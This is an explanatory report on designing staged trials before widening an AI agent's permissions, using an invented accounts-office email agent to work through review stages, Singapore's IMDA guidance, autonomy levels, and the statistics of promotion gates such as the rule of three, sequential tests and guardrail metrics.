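# Staged trials for widening AI agent permissions: protocol design and evaluation windows

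## What a staged trial of agent autonomy is

A staged trial of agent autonomy is a method for deciding how much an AI system may do before a person checks its work. An organisation first runs the system under close human review, which it keeps unchanged for a while. It then loosens the review only if the results meet conditions it wrote down at the start.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. This report uses the description in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in which an agent is software that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Usually a large language model does the planning, and it acts through tools, which are pieces of software that let it search a database, change a file or send a message.

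Suppose suppliers keep emailing a company's accounts office to ask when the company will pay their invoices. An agent reads each email, looks up the invoice and drafts a reply, which a clerk reads and sends. After a few months, the company would like the agent to send the replies itself.

A *permission* is an action the agent may take, together with any limits on it. Saving a draft is one permission. Sending is another, which the company can limit, for instance by allowing replies only to addresses already in the supplier file and never about bank details. *Autonomy* is how far the agent may act without a person approving or reviewing each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that permissions and autonomy can vary separately. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has few permissions and a lot of autonomy.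 An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more permissions and less autonomy.

A *stage* is a period in which permissions and human review both stay fixed, so the months of drafting are one stage. The *gate* at its end is the set of written conditions that must hold before the next stage begins. The *evaluation window* is the set of emails, the period of time, or both, that the company uses to judge whether those conditions hold. Moving the agent to a stage with more autonomy is *promotion*, and moving it back is *demotion*. The *context* of the evidence is the model version, tools, users, tasks and environment in which the company gathered it. Good results on routine questions about unpaid invoices are very little evidence of how the agent would handle contract disputes.

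### From shadow running to sampled review

Trials of this kind usually go through four stages, though teams rename them and sometimes skip one.

In shadow running, the agent receives the real incoming mail and writes replies that are never sent, while the clerk answers as before. The team compares the two sets of replies. IMDA advises organisations to test agents in conditions close to production, but to weigh that realism against the risk of giving them too early access to tools that affect the real world. Shadow running is one way to get most of the realism at little risk. But suppliers never see the agent's replies, so the team can't learn how they would react, and the next email in the thread responds to what the clerk wrote.

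The next stage is prior review, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. The clerk sends, edits or discards each draft, and the team can count how often each happens. If the clerk sends 98% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be good or the clerk may have stopped reading them, so the count alone is weak evidence. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of approval, and IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has behaved well so far. The May 2026 version of IMDA's guidance therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A more direct check is to include drafts with known errors and count how many the clerk catches.

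In the third stage, retrospective review of every case, the agent sends each email and a clerk reads it afterwards, perhaps by the end of the next day. Mistakes now reach suppliers, so this is the first stage that can measure actual harm, and the count is complete except for any mistakes the clerk misses. This kind of review suits actions that someone can undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where a mistake means rescheduling, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also lists sending communications, alongside making payments and permanently deleting data, among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require human approval. Letting the accounts agent send emails is therefore a bigger step than it sounds, and the company has good reason to keep prior review for some kinds of email even if the trial goes well.

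In sampled review, the clerk reads only a random share of what the agent sent. This stage brings most of the labour saving, but a rare fault can sit in the unread emails for weeks. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, runs part of its internal IT support this way. Its agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos sorted the ticket types by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight before the agent went live, which is a sensible way to choose starting stages. The published account does not give the size of the audited cross-section or an error rate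 at which password resets would go back to an engineer.

Many agents should stop partway to full autonomy. Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, uses an agent to draft memos on where a client's wealth comes from, while people still handle validation and approval.

### Five user roles and a certificate

Feng and colleagues give the most detailed account of what changes when review is loosened. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sort agents by the role left to the user. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

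1. The user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. The user is a collaborator. Both edit a shared plan and split the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences and expert advice along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
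4. The user is an approver. The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
5. The user is an observer. The agent delivers the finished report, and the user can read the activity log or hit an emergency off-switch, nothing else.

These levels do not correspond exactly to the stages of a trial. A clerk who approves every outgoing email could be an operator or an approver, depending on who does the planning. A clerk who reads sent emails is an observer whether they read every one or one in twenty, but that difference matters a great deal in a trial because it determines how many errors anyone finds. The levels describe how an agent and its user work together, so a protocol must also specify how much checking happens afterwards.

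The essay does add the claim that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-scoped task. So a better model doesn't by itself justify skipping a stage.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and operating environment. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private evaluations, then either issues the certificate or asks the developer for revisions.

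The certificate lapses when the conditions it was based on change. Giving the agent a tool that can alter a database could invalidate it, as could moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer then repeats the procedure, which is faster if the update is minor. Staged trials need the same rule, because if the company swaps the model behind its email agent, the months of clean drafts will have come from a system it no longer runs.

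Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester sets a pass threshold *T* for accuracy or task completion and runs the agent alone. If the agent reaches *T*, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes, and the least help it needs to pass determines its level.

This is in slight tension with the essay's premise, because how much help an agent needs depends largely on its capability. The threshold is also an average, so with *T* at 90%, an agent that completes 95% of its tasks and leaks a customer file in one of the others passes at level 5. A gate needs separate limits for such harm.

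### What Singapore's guidance asks for

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched IMDA's framework at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised the text in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

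In its passage on gradual rollout, IMDA asks organisations to consider introducing agents step by step, "to control the amount of risk exposure". They can start with trained or experienced users, vetted tool connections and lower-risk internal systems, then widen each. The passage sets no sample size or evaluation window, so an organisation could follow it and still move to the next step because a month had passed without complaints.

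IMDA's example is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. In October 2025 GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code. The first phase limited the agents to lower-risk systems and barred connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Meanwhile GovTech built central logging, trialled a controlled route to approved connections and tested its safeguards by attacking them. The second phase, which was just starting in May 2026, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get the new connections first.

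That ordering is clever because unfamiliar tools go to familiar users, which makes faults easier to trace. The lessons GovTech reports from the first phase are mostly practical, such as network configuration problems and approvers worn down by constant requests. To reduce those requests, it let users choose sandboxes, closed-off environments in which an agent can run some commands without asking. IMDA's account describes a phased rollout with real safeguards, but it mentions no threshold that had to be met before the second phase could begin.

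IMDA is firmer about reviewing agents after changes. In the May version, it tells organisations to define what triggers a new review, such as model updates, modified tools, a changed business context or degraded performance. A reworded prompt may need only a light check, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full governance review. This resembles Feng and colleagues' renewal rule, except that the organisation itself takes the outside body's role.

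### What the protocol fixes before the first case

The *protocol* is the document that makes a gradual rollout a trial. It specifies eight things before any results come in. The entries for the email agent below are invented. The next section discusses whether 400 replies would be enough.

| Element | What it settles | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | What counts as one case | One supplier email and the reply to it |
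| Sample size | How many cases the gate needs | 400 replies |
| Evaluation window | Which cases, and over what period | The first 400 replies from 1 March, over at least four weeks including a month-end |
| Context | Where the evidence applies | One model version, existing suppliers, payment queries in English |
| Success metrics | What the wider permission should improve | Median time to reply |
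| Guardrails | What must not worsen beyond a stated limit | Wrong dates or amounts: at most one percentage point above the clerks' own rate |
| Who decides | Who judges the gate | The head of accounts, using a count by someone outside the team that built the agent |
| Demotion triggers | What sends the agent back | Any disclosure of another supplier's data; any change of model |

The unit matters because one supplier may write twelve times about the same invoice, and twelve replies based on the same misreading are closer to one error than to twelve. A *guardrail* here, as in online product experiments, is a measure that must not worsen beyond a stated limit, regardless of the success metrics. IMDA uses the word differently, for software that constrains an agent's behaviour. The one percentage point in the table is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening of a guardrail that the protocol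 accepts.

In IMDA's illustration of roles, senior leaders set the permitted uses and product teams define phased rollouts. Product teams know the agent best, but they also tend to want it given wider permissions, which is a reason to have someone else tally the trial's results.

A team has to set the protocol before it collects the data, because a team that picks its window afterwards can nearly always find a good one. Suppose the email agent makes a serious error in 2% of its replies, independently, and must send 100 consecutive replies without one to pass. If the company names the hundred in advance, the agent passes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the company instead collects 1,000 replies, cuts them into ten blocks of 100 and presents the best block, the chance that at least one block has no serious errors is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^10, or about 76%. If the hundred may start anywhere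 in the thousand, the chance rises to roughly 97%, even though the agent's error rate is still 2%.

A team can end up counting only the weeks in which an agent did well, even if nobody cheats. It might have reasonable grounds for each exclusion, such as a login fault in the first week and an unusual month-end in the third. The team can also choose among metrics and groups of users, and each extra choice gives a bad agent another chance to look good.

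A team learns things during a trial that it could not have known at the start. IMDA recommends gradual rollout because organisations cannot anticipate every risk before deployment. A protocol can allow for this by letting anyone halt the agent at any time over a harm that nobody listed, and by letting the team tighten a guardrail at any time. However, a change that makes the gate easier to pass takes effect only with a new window, on cases that nobody has seen yet.

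## How many cases and how long a window a stage needs

The protocol for the email agent requires 400 replies over at least four weeks, and neither number came from a calculation. Whether 400 is enough depends on which failure the company is worried about. If the agent gets one amount in fifty wrong, 400 replies will contain about eight examples. If it discloses another supplier's data once in 5,000 replies, they will probably contain none.

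### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent sends its 400 replies and not one of them discloses anybody's data. The true rate of disclosure, p, is still unlikely to be exactly zero. What the company can work out is how high p could be before a clean record becomes hard to believe. If every reply carries the same chance p of a disclosure, independently of the rest, then n replies in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

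(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n independent cases without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three.

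Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were claiming keyhole operations without any complications. The 1995 paper gives the rule for samples larger than 30.

| Clean cases | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
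|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After 400 clean replies, an office that answers 100 supplier emails a day still can't rule out three disclosures every four days, a rate no head of accounts would accept.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or 300 days of that office's mail. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem with miles driven. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses it for language models. Two thousand runs of a model typically produce no failure, so researchers can put an upper limit on the failure rate but can't tell whether further training lowered it. The paper's workaround is to alter the model until the failure becomes common, measure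 the rate there and extrapolate back. That may help a laboratory that can adjust the model's internals. A company that rents its model usually can't, and for harms this rare it does better to withhold the permission. For example, if the email agent is never allowed to write about bank details, the company doesn't have to estimate how often it would get them wrong.

The value of a clean record also depends on how carefully someone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them that when a study reports "no serious adverse effects", they should ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. The company can measure thoroughness by planting known errors in the replies, as the previous section suggested. A clerk who catches only half of them has in effect checked 200 replies instead of 400, so the limit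 doubles to 1.5%.

The rule of three works best for harms that hardly ever happen without the agent. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems among such patients even without the painkiller, so they added comparison groups. Clerks also get dates and amounts wrong, so the company needs a non-inferiority test to check whether the agent makes more of these mistakes than they do.

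The 5% threshold is arbitrary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead derives a threshold from L, the number of times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Releasing is the better choice once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1 in L. With L at 100 and even odds at the start, the paper's method requires 915 clean runs if the harm would occur once in 100 runs, 9,204 if once in 1,000 and 92,097 if once in 10,000. These figures are fairly strict, since the plain (1 − p)^n formula requires only 459 runs in the first case. With either method, the rarity of the harm affects the sample size far more than the choice of confidence level does.

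It's easy to mistake the limit for an estimate. If the finance director multiplies 0.75% by the cost of a disclosure, the expected loss is about three times too high. After 400 clean replies, someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 402, or 0.25%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. It recommends expressing all existing knowledge as a starting probability distribution (a prior) and using the whole updated distribution, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If each reply uses three tools and 100 replies are clean, adding the 3% limits for each tool gives 9%, although the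 limit for a whole reply is still 3%.

The Bayesian advice is right for cost estimates. At a gate, though, the plain limit has the practical advantage that nobody has to negotiate a prior with the team that wants the promotion.

### What one or two failures cost

Real trials produce failures, and a protocol can allow for some. When failures are rare and the expected number in n cases is λ = np, where p is the failure rate, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is about λe^(−λ). These sum to 5% when λ = 4.74, so a gate that allows one failure needs 4.74/p cases. A gate that allows two needs 6.30/p.

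*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, lists these factors for engineers who test factory equipment. The table applies them to agents at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Factor | Cases to show under 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
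| 5 | 10.51 | 1,051 | 10,510 | 105,100 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) does the exact version of this calculation for control software trained by trial and error. Certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The company has to choose its row in advance. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1%, and the company wants to pass such an agent no more than 5% of the time. It plans on 300 clean replies, sees a failure and extends the trial to 474 replies with one failure allowed. After a second failure, it extends again to 630 with two allowed. Each rule on its own passes this agent 5% of the time, but the three in succession pass it about 9% of the time.

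A second chance is legitimate if the protocol includes it from the start. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* gives such a plan for distinguishing a 1% defect rate from a 5% one. The inspector checks 108 items and accepts the batch if two or fewer are defective. If three or four are defective, the inspector checks another 108 and accepts the batch if the total across both samples is four or fewer. With the second sample included in the calculation, the plan rejects a batch with a 1% defect rate about 5% of the time and accepts one with a 5% rate about 10% of the time.

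### How often good and bad agents pass

A gate can go wrong by stopping a good agent or by passing a bad one. Its *operating characteristic* is the chance that an agent passes, for each possible true failure rate. In factory inspection, where the idea comes from, the chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk.

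A rule that demands 12 successes in 12 runs allows no failures, but an agent that succeeds 90% of the time still has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of passing. If the team reruns the trial after each small prompt change, and none of the changes helps, the agent has a 73% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

| True failure rate | Passes 12 successes in 12 | Passes no failures in 300 | Passes at most 6 failures in 400 |
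|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 94% | 22% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 89% | 5% | 89% |
| 2% | 78% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 3% | 69% | 0.01% | 4% |
| 10% | 28% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The middle gate keeps bad agents out, but it also rejects 78% of agents whose failure rate is half the limit. NIST criticizes short zero-failure tests of equipment for the same reason, calling them less "fair" to the supplier. The gate in the last column is more sensible for ordinary mistakes. It passes most agents with a 1% failure rate and very few with a 3% rate, and it fits within the 400 replies the company already planned.

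Several proposals for testing agents set strict-sounding thresholds without working out this curve. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) suggests ten runs with at least 90% success for ordinary scenarios, and 50 runs with no failures for risky ones such as handling personal data. Its experiments did not test these thresholds. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass the first test 38% of the time, and one that leaks personal data in 1% of runs would pass the second about 60% of the time.

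*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) goes further and requires every repeat of every safety test to succeed. With 100 tests and five repeats each, an agent that breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 runs still has a 61% chance of passing, if its runs are independent. A 100% pass rate is a reasonable requirement, but it does not show that the failure rate is zero.

It matters how often a gate lets a bad agent through, because an organisation applies the same rule again and again, often to agents whose builders want them promoted. Some statisticians reject such operating characteristics as a basis for interpreting data. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book of the same name, argued that the evidence lies in how well each hypothesis predicts the results actually seen (the likelihood principle), and that what the experimenter would have done with other results is irrelevant.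 That is a serious argument about what to believe after one trial, but an organisation choosing a gate also needs to know how the rule performs over many uses.

### Looking at the results before the end

Most teams will check a dashboard daily. This changes the trial's error rates only if the team is allowed to end the trial based on what it sees.

Suppose the agent and the clerks are equally quick, and the company tests for a difference in speed at the 5% level. One test at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Five equally spaced tests as the data accumulate give at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Five tests on separate samples would do so 23% of the time; the accumulating figure is lower because each test reuses the data from the one before. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in 1969 and calculated exact results for yes-or-no outcomes. James Lind Library's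 *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's later result that ten tests raise the chance of a false alarm to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten tests brings it back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that the protocol specify the number and timing of the tests.

A schedule of stricter thresholds like this is a group-sequential boundary. Pocock's version uses one threshold throughout, about 1.6% for five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's starts far stricter, below 0.001% at the first of five looks, and relaxes to about 4.1% at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's seems better for promoting an agent, since early results come from few cases and there is rarely a good reason to rush. A lax boundary is fine for demotion, however. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a course text, points out that without interim looks,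 patients may go on receiving a treatment that the data already show to be inferior. Suppliers dealing with a bad agent are in a similar position, and a false alarm only returns them to human replies.

Group-sequential plans still require the team to schedule when it looks at the results. With a confidence sequence, the team can look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. The sequence gives an interval after each case, and the chance that any of these intervals ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

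In a simple method, the team takes each possible failure rate p and compares the probability of the record so far under p with the average of that probability over all rates from 0 to 100%. If p is the true rate, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 times the probability under p is at most 5%, however long the trial runs. So the team can rule out any rate for which that has happened. After n cases without a failure, the ratio of the average to the probability under p is 1/((n + 1)(1 − p)^n), so at n = 1,000 the team can rule out every rate above about 1.0%. The limit for a fixed sample was 0.3%, so the freedom to stop at any moment makes the limit about three times higher here. An average that gives more weight to low rates narrows the gap.

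*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for a different quantity, the chance that the next case produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers stop when the upper bound on that chance falls below a preset threshold. A company would want to know something close to this before it stops reading every email. But a new kind of failure can be very unlikely while an old kind keeps recurring, so the protocol needs a separate limit on known failures. The guarantee also covers only cases drawn from the same mix of inputs as the tests.

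### Wald's sequential test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a test that allows for checking the results after every case. The company first sets a good failure rate (here 1%), a bad one (here 3%), and the risk it accepts of mistaking either for the other (here 5% each way). It then keeps a running score of how strongly the results favour the bad rate over the good one.

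A failure is three times as likely from an agent with a 3% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, so each failure adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the score. A success is slightly less likely from the 3% agent (97% against 99%), so each success subtracts 0.0204. The agent being tested passes when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.944, and fails when it rises to +2.944.

Dividing 2.944 by 0.0204 gives 144.3, so an agent with no failures passes at run 145. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 54, because 1.099/0.0204 is 53.8. An agent with one failure passes at run 200, and one with two failures passes at run 254. An agent fails if its third failure occurs within the first 20 runs or its fourth within the first 75.

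A fixed test with the same two risks needs about 520 runs, with up to nine failures allowed, while Wald's test takes on average about 290 runs for an agent that fails 1% of the time and 200 for one that fails 3% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer runs on average at either failure rate. ISO (2006), the international standards body, gives the small average sample as the main advantage of sequential inspection.

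Two recent papers apply the sequential test to AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) considers an agent that should succeed 90% of the time and may have slipped to 80%. It estimates that a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs about 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has slipped. The 34 looks too low, since Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that telling 85% reliability from 95% takes 58 sessions with the sequential test and 184 with a fixed one. But the 184 comes from a deliberately conservative formula, and an ordinary fixed test with 5% error each way would need around 90. With these corrections, the sequential test saves about half the runs in the first example and about a third of the sessions in the second, rather than two thirds.

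*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also warns that neither kind of test remains valid if a team "stops when the number looks good". Wald's test lets the company check the results after every run, but the company can stop only when they reach a boundary.

A pass means that the results are much more likely at a failure rate of 1% than at 3%, not that the agent's rate is below 1%. After 145 clean runs, the upper 95% limit on the rate is still 2.0%. An agent that fails about 1.8% of the time has roughly an even chance of passing, and its trial takes nearly 390 runs on average. Some trials run much longer, so NIST's rule of thumb for sequential plans is to stop at three times the size of the matching fixed sample. The protocol should specify what happens then, and the obvious choice is to keep the agent at its current stage.

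In a second paper that year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald let the investigator choose the two risks, which need not be equal. If passing a bad agent is much worse than delaying a good one, the company might accept a 1% risk of the first and a 10% risk of the second. The agent then needs 221 clean runs to pass.

### When 1,000 runs are worth 345

All of these calculations assume that failures occur independently. The British standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states this assumption and notes that one condition may cause several faults in the same item. It advises inspectors to count the item as good or bad and ignore the extra faults.

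Agents often break the assumption, as with the supplier who writes twelve times about one invoice. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of runs per user and r is the correlation between runs from the same user. If r is 0 the runs are independent, and if r is 1 every run from a user turns out the same way. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

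If 50 users supply 20 runs each and the correlation between runs from the same user is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 runs then provide as much evidence as about 345 independent runs (1,000/2.9). If all 1,000 are clean, the upper limit is about 0.9%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 500 users, two each, cuts the design effect to 1.1 and makes them equivalent to about 909 independent runs.

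For the email agent, 400 replies to 50 suppliers, eight each, with the same correlation, provide about as much information as 235 independent replies. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record rises from 0.75% to roughly 1.3%. Clustered failures also make the last gate in the table above more likely to pass a bad agent by luck and more likely to stop a good one. The company could use more suppliers or cap the number of replies counted for each supplier.

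The correlation r is hard to choose because a trial with no failures gives no information about how failures cluster. The company can estimate r from errors in the earlier drafting stage, or assume a value such as 0.1 and check how the answer changes at 0.3. With eight replies per supplier and an r of 0.3, the 400 replies would give only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

Repeating a test case also creates clusters. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* counts a case as passed only if all of its repeats succeed, which is a good test of an agent's consistency. But running each of 50 cases eight times gives results for only 50 distinct cases, and the repeats provide little evidence about how the agent handles invoices that the test set leaves out.

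### Why the window also needs a length in weeks

At 100 emails a day, the agent finishes its 400 replies in four working days, and 145 clean runs take a day and a half. The calculations so far allow windows this short. NIST notes that for equipment with a constant failure rate, ten tools running for 100 hours are equivalent to one tool running for 1,000. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, explains that a constant rate excludes early failures, wear and improvement during the test. In an accounts office, the rate can also change over time, but for different reasons.

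Work comes in weekly and monthly cycles. Mondays bring the weekend's backlog, and month-end brings partial payments, corrected invoices and impatient suppliers. A four-day window in the middle of the month would miss the month-end problems. A four-week window will usually include one month-end, but everything that goes wrong during it may have the same cause, such as a late update to the payment records. One month-end is therefore closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones, and a window that includes two is much better.

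Some harms surface late. A clerk can spot a rude reply the same afternoon, but a supplier given the wrong payment date may complain only after that date has passed. Suppose half of such complaints arrive within two weeks of the reply, half of the rest in the next two weeks, and so on. If the agent sends its replies evenly over 28 days and the company judges the gate on the last day, only about 46% of the complaints will have arrived. Waiting another four weeks without adding new cases raises this to 86%. The protocol therefore needs a follow-up period after the last case. Wald's test needs one too, because it counts a reply as a success before anyone has had time to complain.

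Users' behavior also changes during a trial. In the first week, clerks read the agent's work closely, and colleagues may send it only easy questions. Later they trust it more, check less and pass on harder questions. The failure rate can then rise even though the software hasn't changed, so the early weeks can make the agent look more reliable than it is. The rate can also fall as people learn which requests the agent handles badly.

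Plotting cumulative failures against the number of cases is a quick way to check whether the failure rate is stable. A roughly straight line suggests that it is, and an upward bend means failures are becoming more frequent. NIST gives the example of a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours, with five of the failures in the first 389 hours. A formal test put the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance at about 1.1%. Engineers were fixing the prototype after each failure, so the overall average understated how reliable it had become. In an agent trial, such fixes change the context, so the fixed version needs its own window.

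Rare task types also make a trial longer. If disputed invoices make up 2% of the mail, 400 replies will include about eight of them. Eight clean replies give an upper limit of 31%, which is very weak evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule of three to subgroups such as an age band, and the same calculation shows when a subgroup is too small to judge. The company would need 5,000 replies, or 50 working days, to see 100 disputed invoices in the ordinary mail. It can test the agent on old disputes in the meantime, or leave disputes under prior review and promote the agent for everything else.

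Once the agent reaches sampled review, the window gets longer again, because only the replies that someone reads count towards n. If a clerk reads one reply in 20, the agent has to send 8,000 replies for the clerk to read 400, which takes 80 working days. Factories use a similar method called skip-lot sampling. After inspectors accept a set number of batches in a row, they check only a random fraction of batches. If they reject one, they go back to checking every batch.

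The email protocol should therefore require both a minimum number of cases and a minimum length of time before the gate opens. If they come from enough suppliers, 400 replies can support a simple limit on the number of wrong dates and amounts, but they can't show that disclosures are rare enough to stop checking for them. The company could keep its 400 replies but sample them across eight weeks that include two month-ends, then wait four more weeks for complaints before it decides.

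## Guardrail metrics in online product experiments

Web companies often must decide whether to release a change that improves one measure but may worsen another. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups. If a music service redesigns its home page and people play more music, the change looks good unless the extra music is replacing time they spent on podcasts.

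The accounts office has the same problem. Its agent will almost certainly answer suppliers faster than the clerks do, but a fast reply can still contain the wrong payment date.

### The rule Spotify uses

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify turns the results of a test into a recommendation. Its platform recommends releasing a change only if four conditions hold:

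1. At least one success metric is significantly better in the group with the change.
2. Every guardrail is significantly non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin.
3. No metric is significantly worse, including metrics that the team only monitors.
4. The experiment passes checks on its own quality.

In the paper's example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts. The team also monitors the share of users whose app crashes, but sets no margin for it.

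The second and third conditions put the burden of proof on opposite sides. A deterioration test assumes that nothing has got worse, so a harmful change will often pass it in a small experiment. A non-inferiority test assumes that the guardrail has worsened by the full margin, and a small experiment usually has too little data to pass it. An agent's promotion gate needs the non-inferiority test, because otherwise a team could win promotion for its agent by collecting too little data. Schultzberg and colleagues concede that passing a deterioration test is no evidence that a metric is unharmed. Spotify uses deterioration tests partly because they don't require a margin.

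Deterioration tests also help identify margins that are too wide. Suppose the clerks get dates or amounts wrong in 2% of replies, the agent does so in 2.5%, and each handles 20,000 emails. With a margin of one percentage point, the agent is non-inferior, but it is also clearly worse than the clerks, so Spotify's rule would block it. Although this contradicts the margin the company chose, the company can hold the agent at its stage until whoever set the margin confirms that half a percentage point of extra errors is acceptable.

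One quality check is to count the cases in each group. Suppose software assigns 10,000 emails at random in equal shares, but the results include 4,700 for the agent and 5,300 for the clerks. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. Perhaps the agent times out on long threads and the system passes them to a clerk. The agent's record would then leave out its hardest emails, making the comparison invalid.

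### How many cases a guardrail needs

For a guardrail that counts failures, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the failure rate in both groups and d is the non-inferiority margin. The two z values come from the normal distribution. The first is 1.645 if the company accepts a 5% risk of passing an agent that is worse by the full margin. The second is 0.842 if it wants 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of passing an agent exactly as good as the clerks.

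With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

The company therefore needs about 2,400 emails answered by the agent and 2,400 answered by clerks, which takes 48 working days at 100 emails a day. The 400 replies in its protocol are far too few, because with 400 in each group, an agent exactly as good as the clerks would pass only about 26% of the time. The company could keep its 400 replies if it switched to a fixed limit, such as the six failures allowed in the previous section, because a fixed limit requires no data on the clerks.

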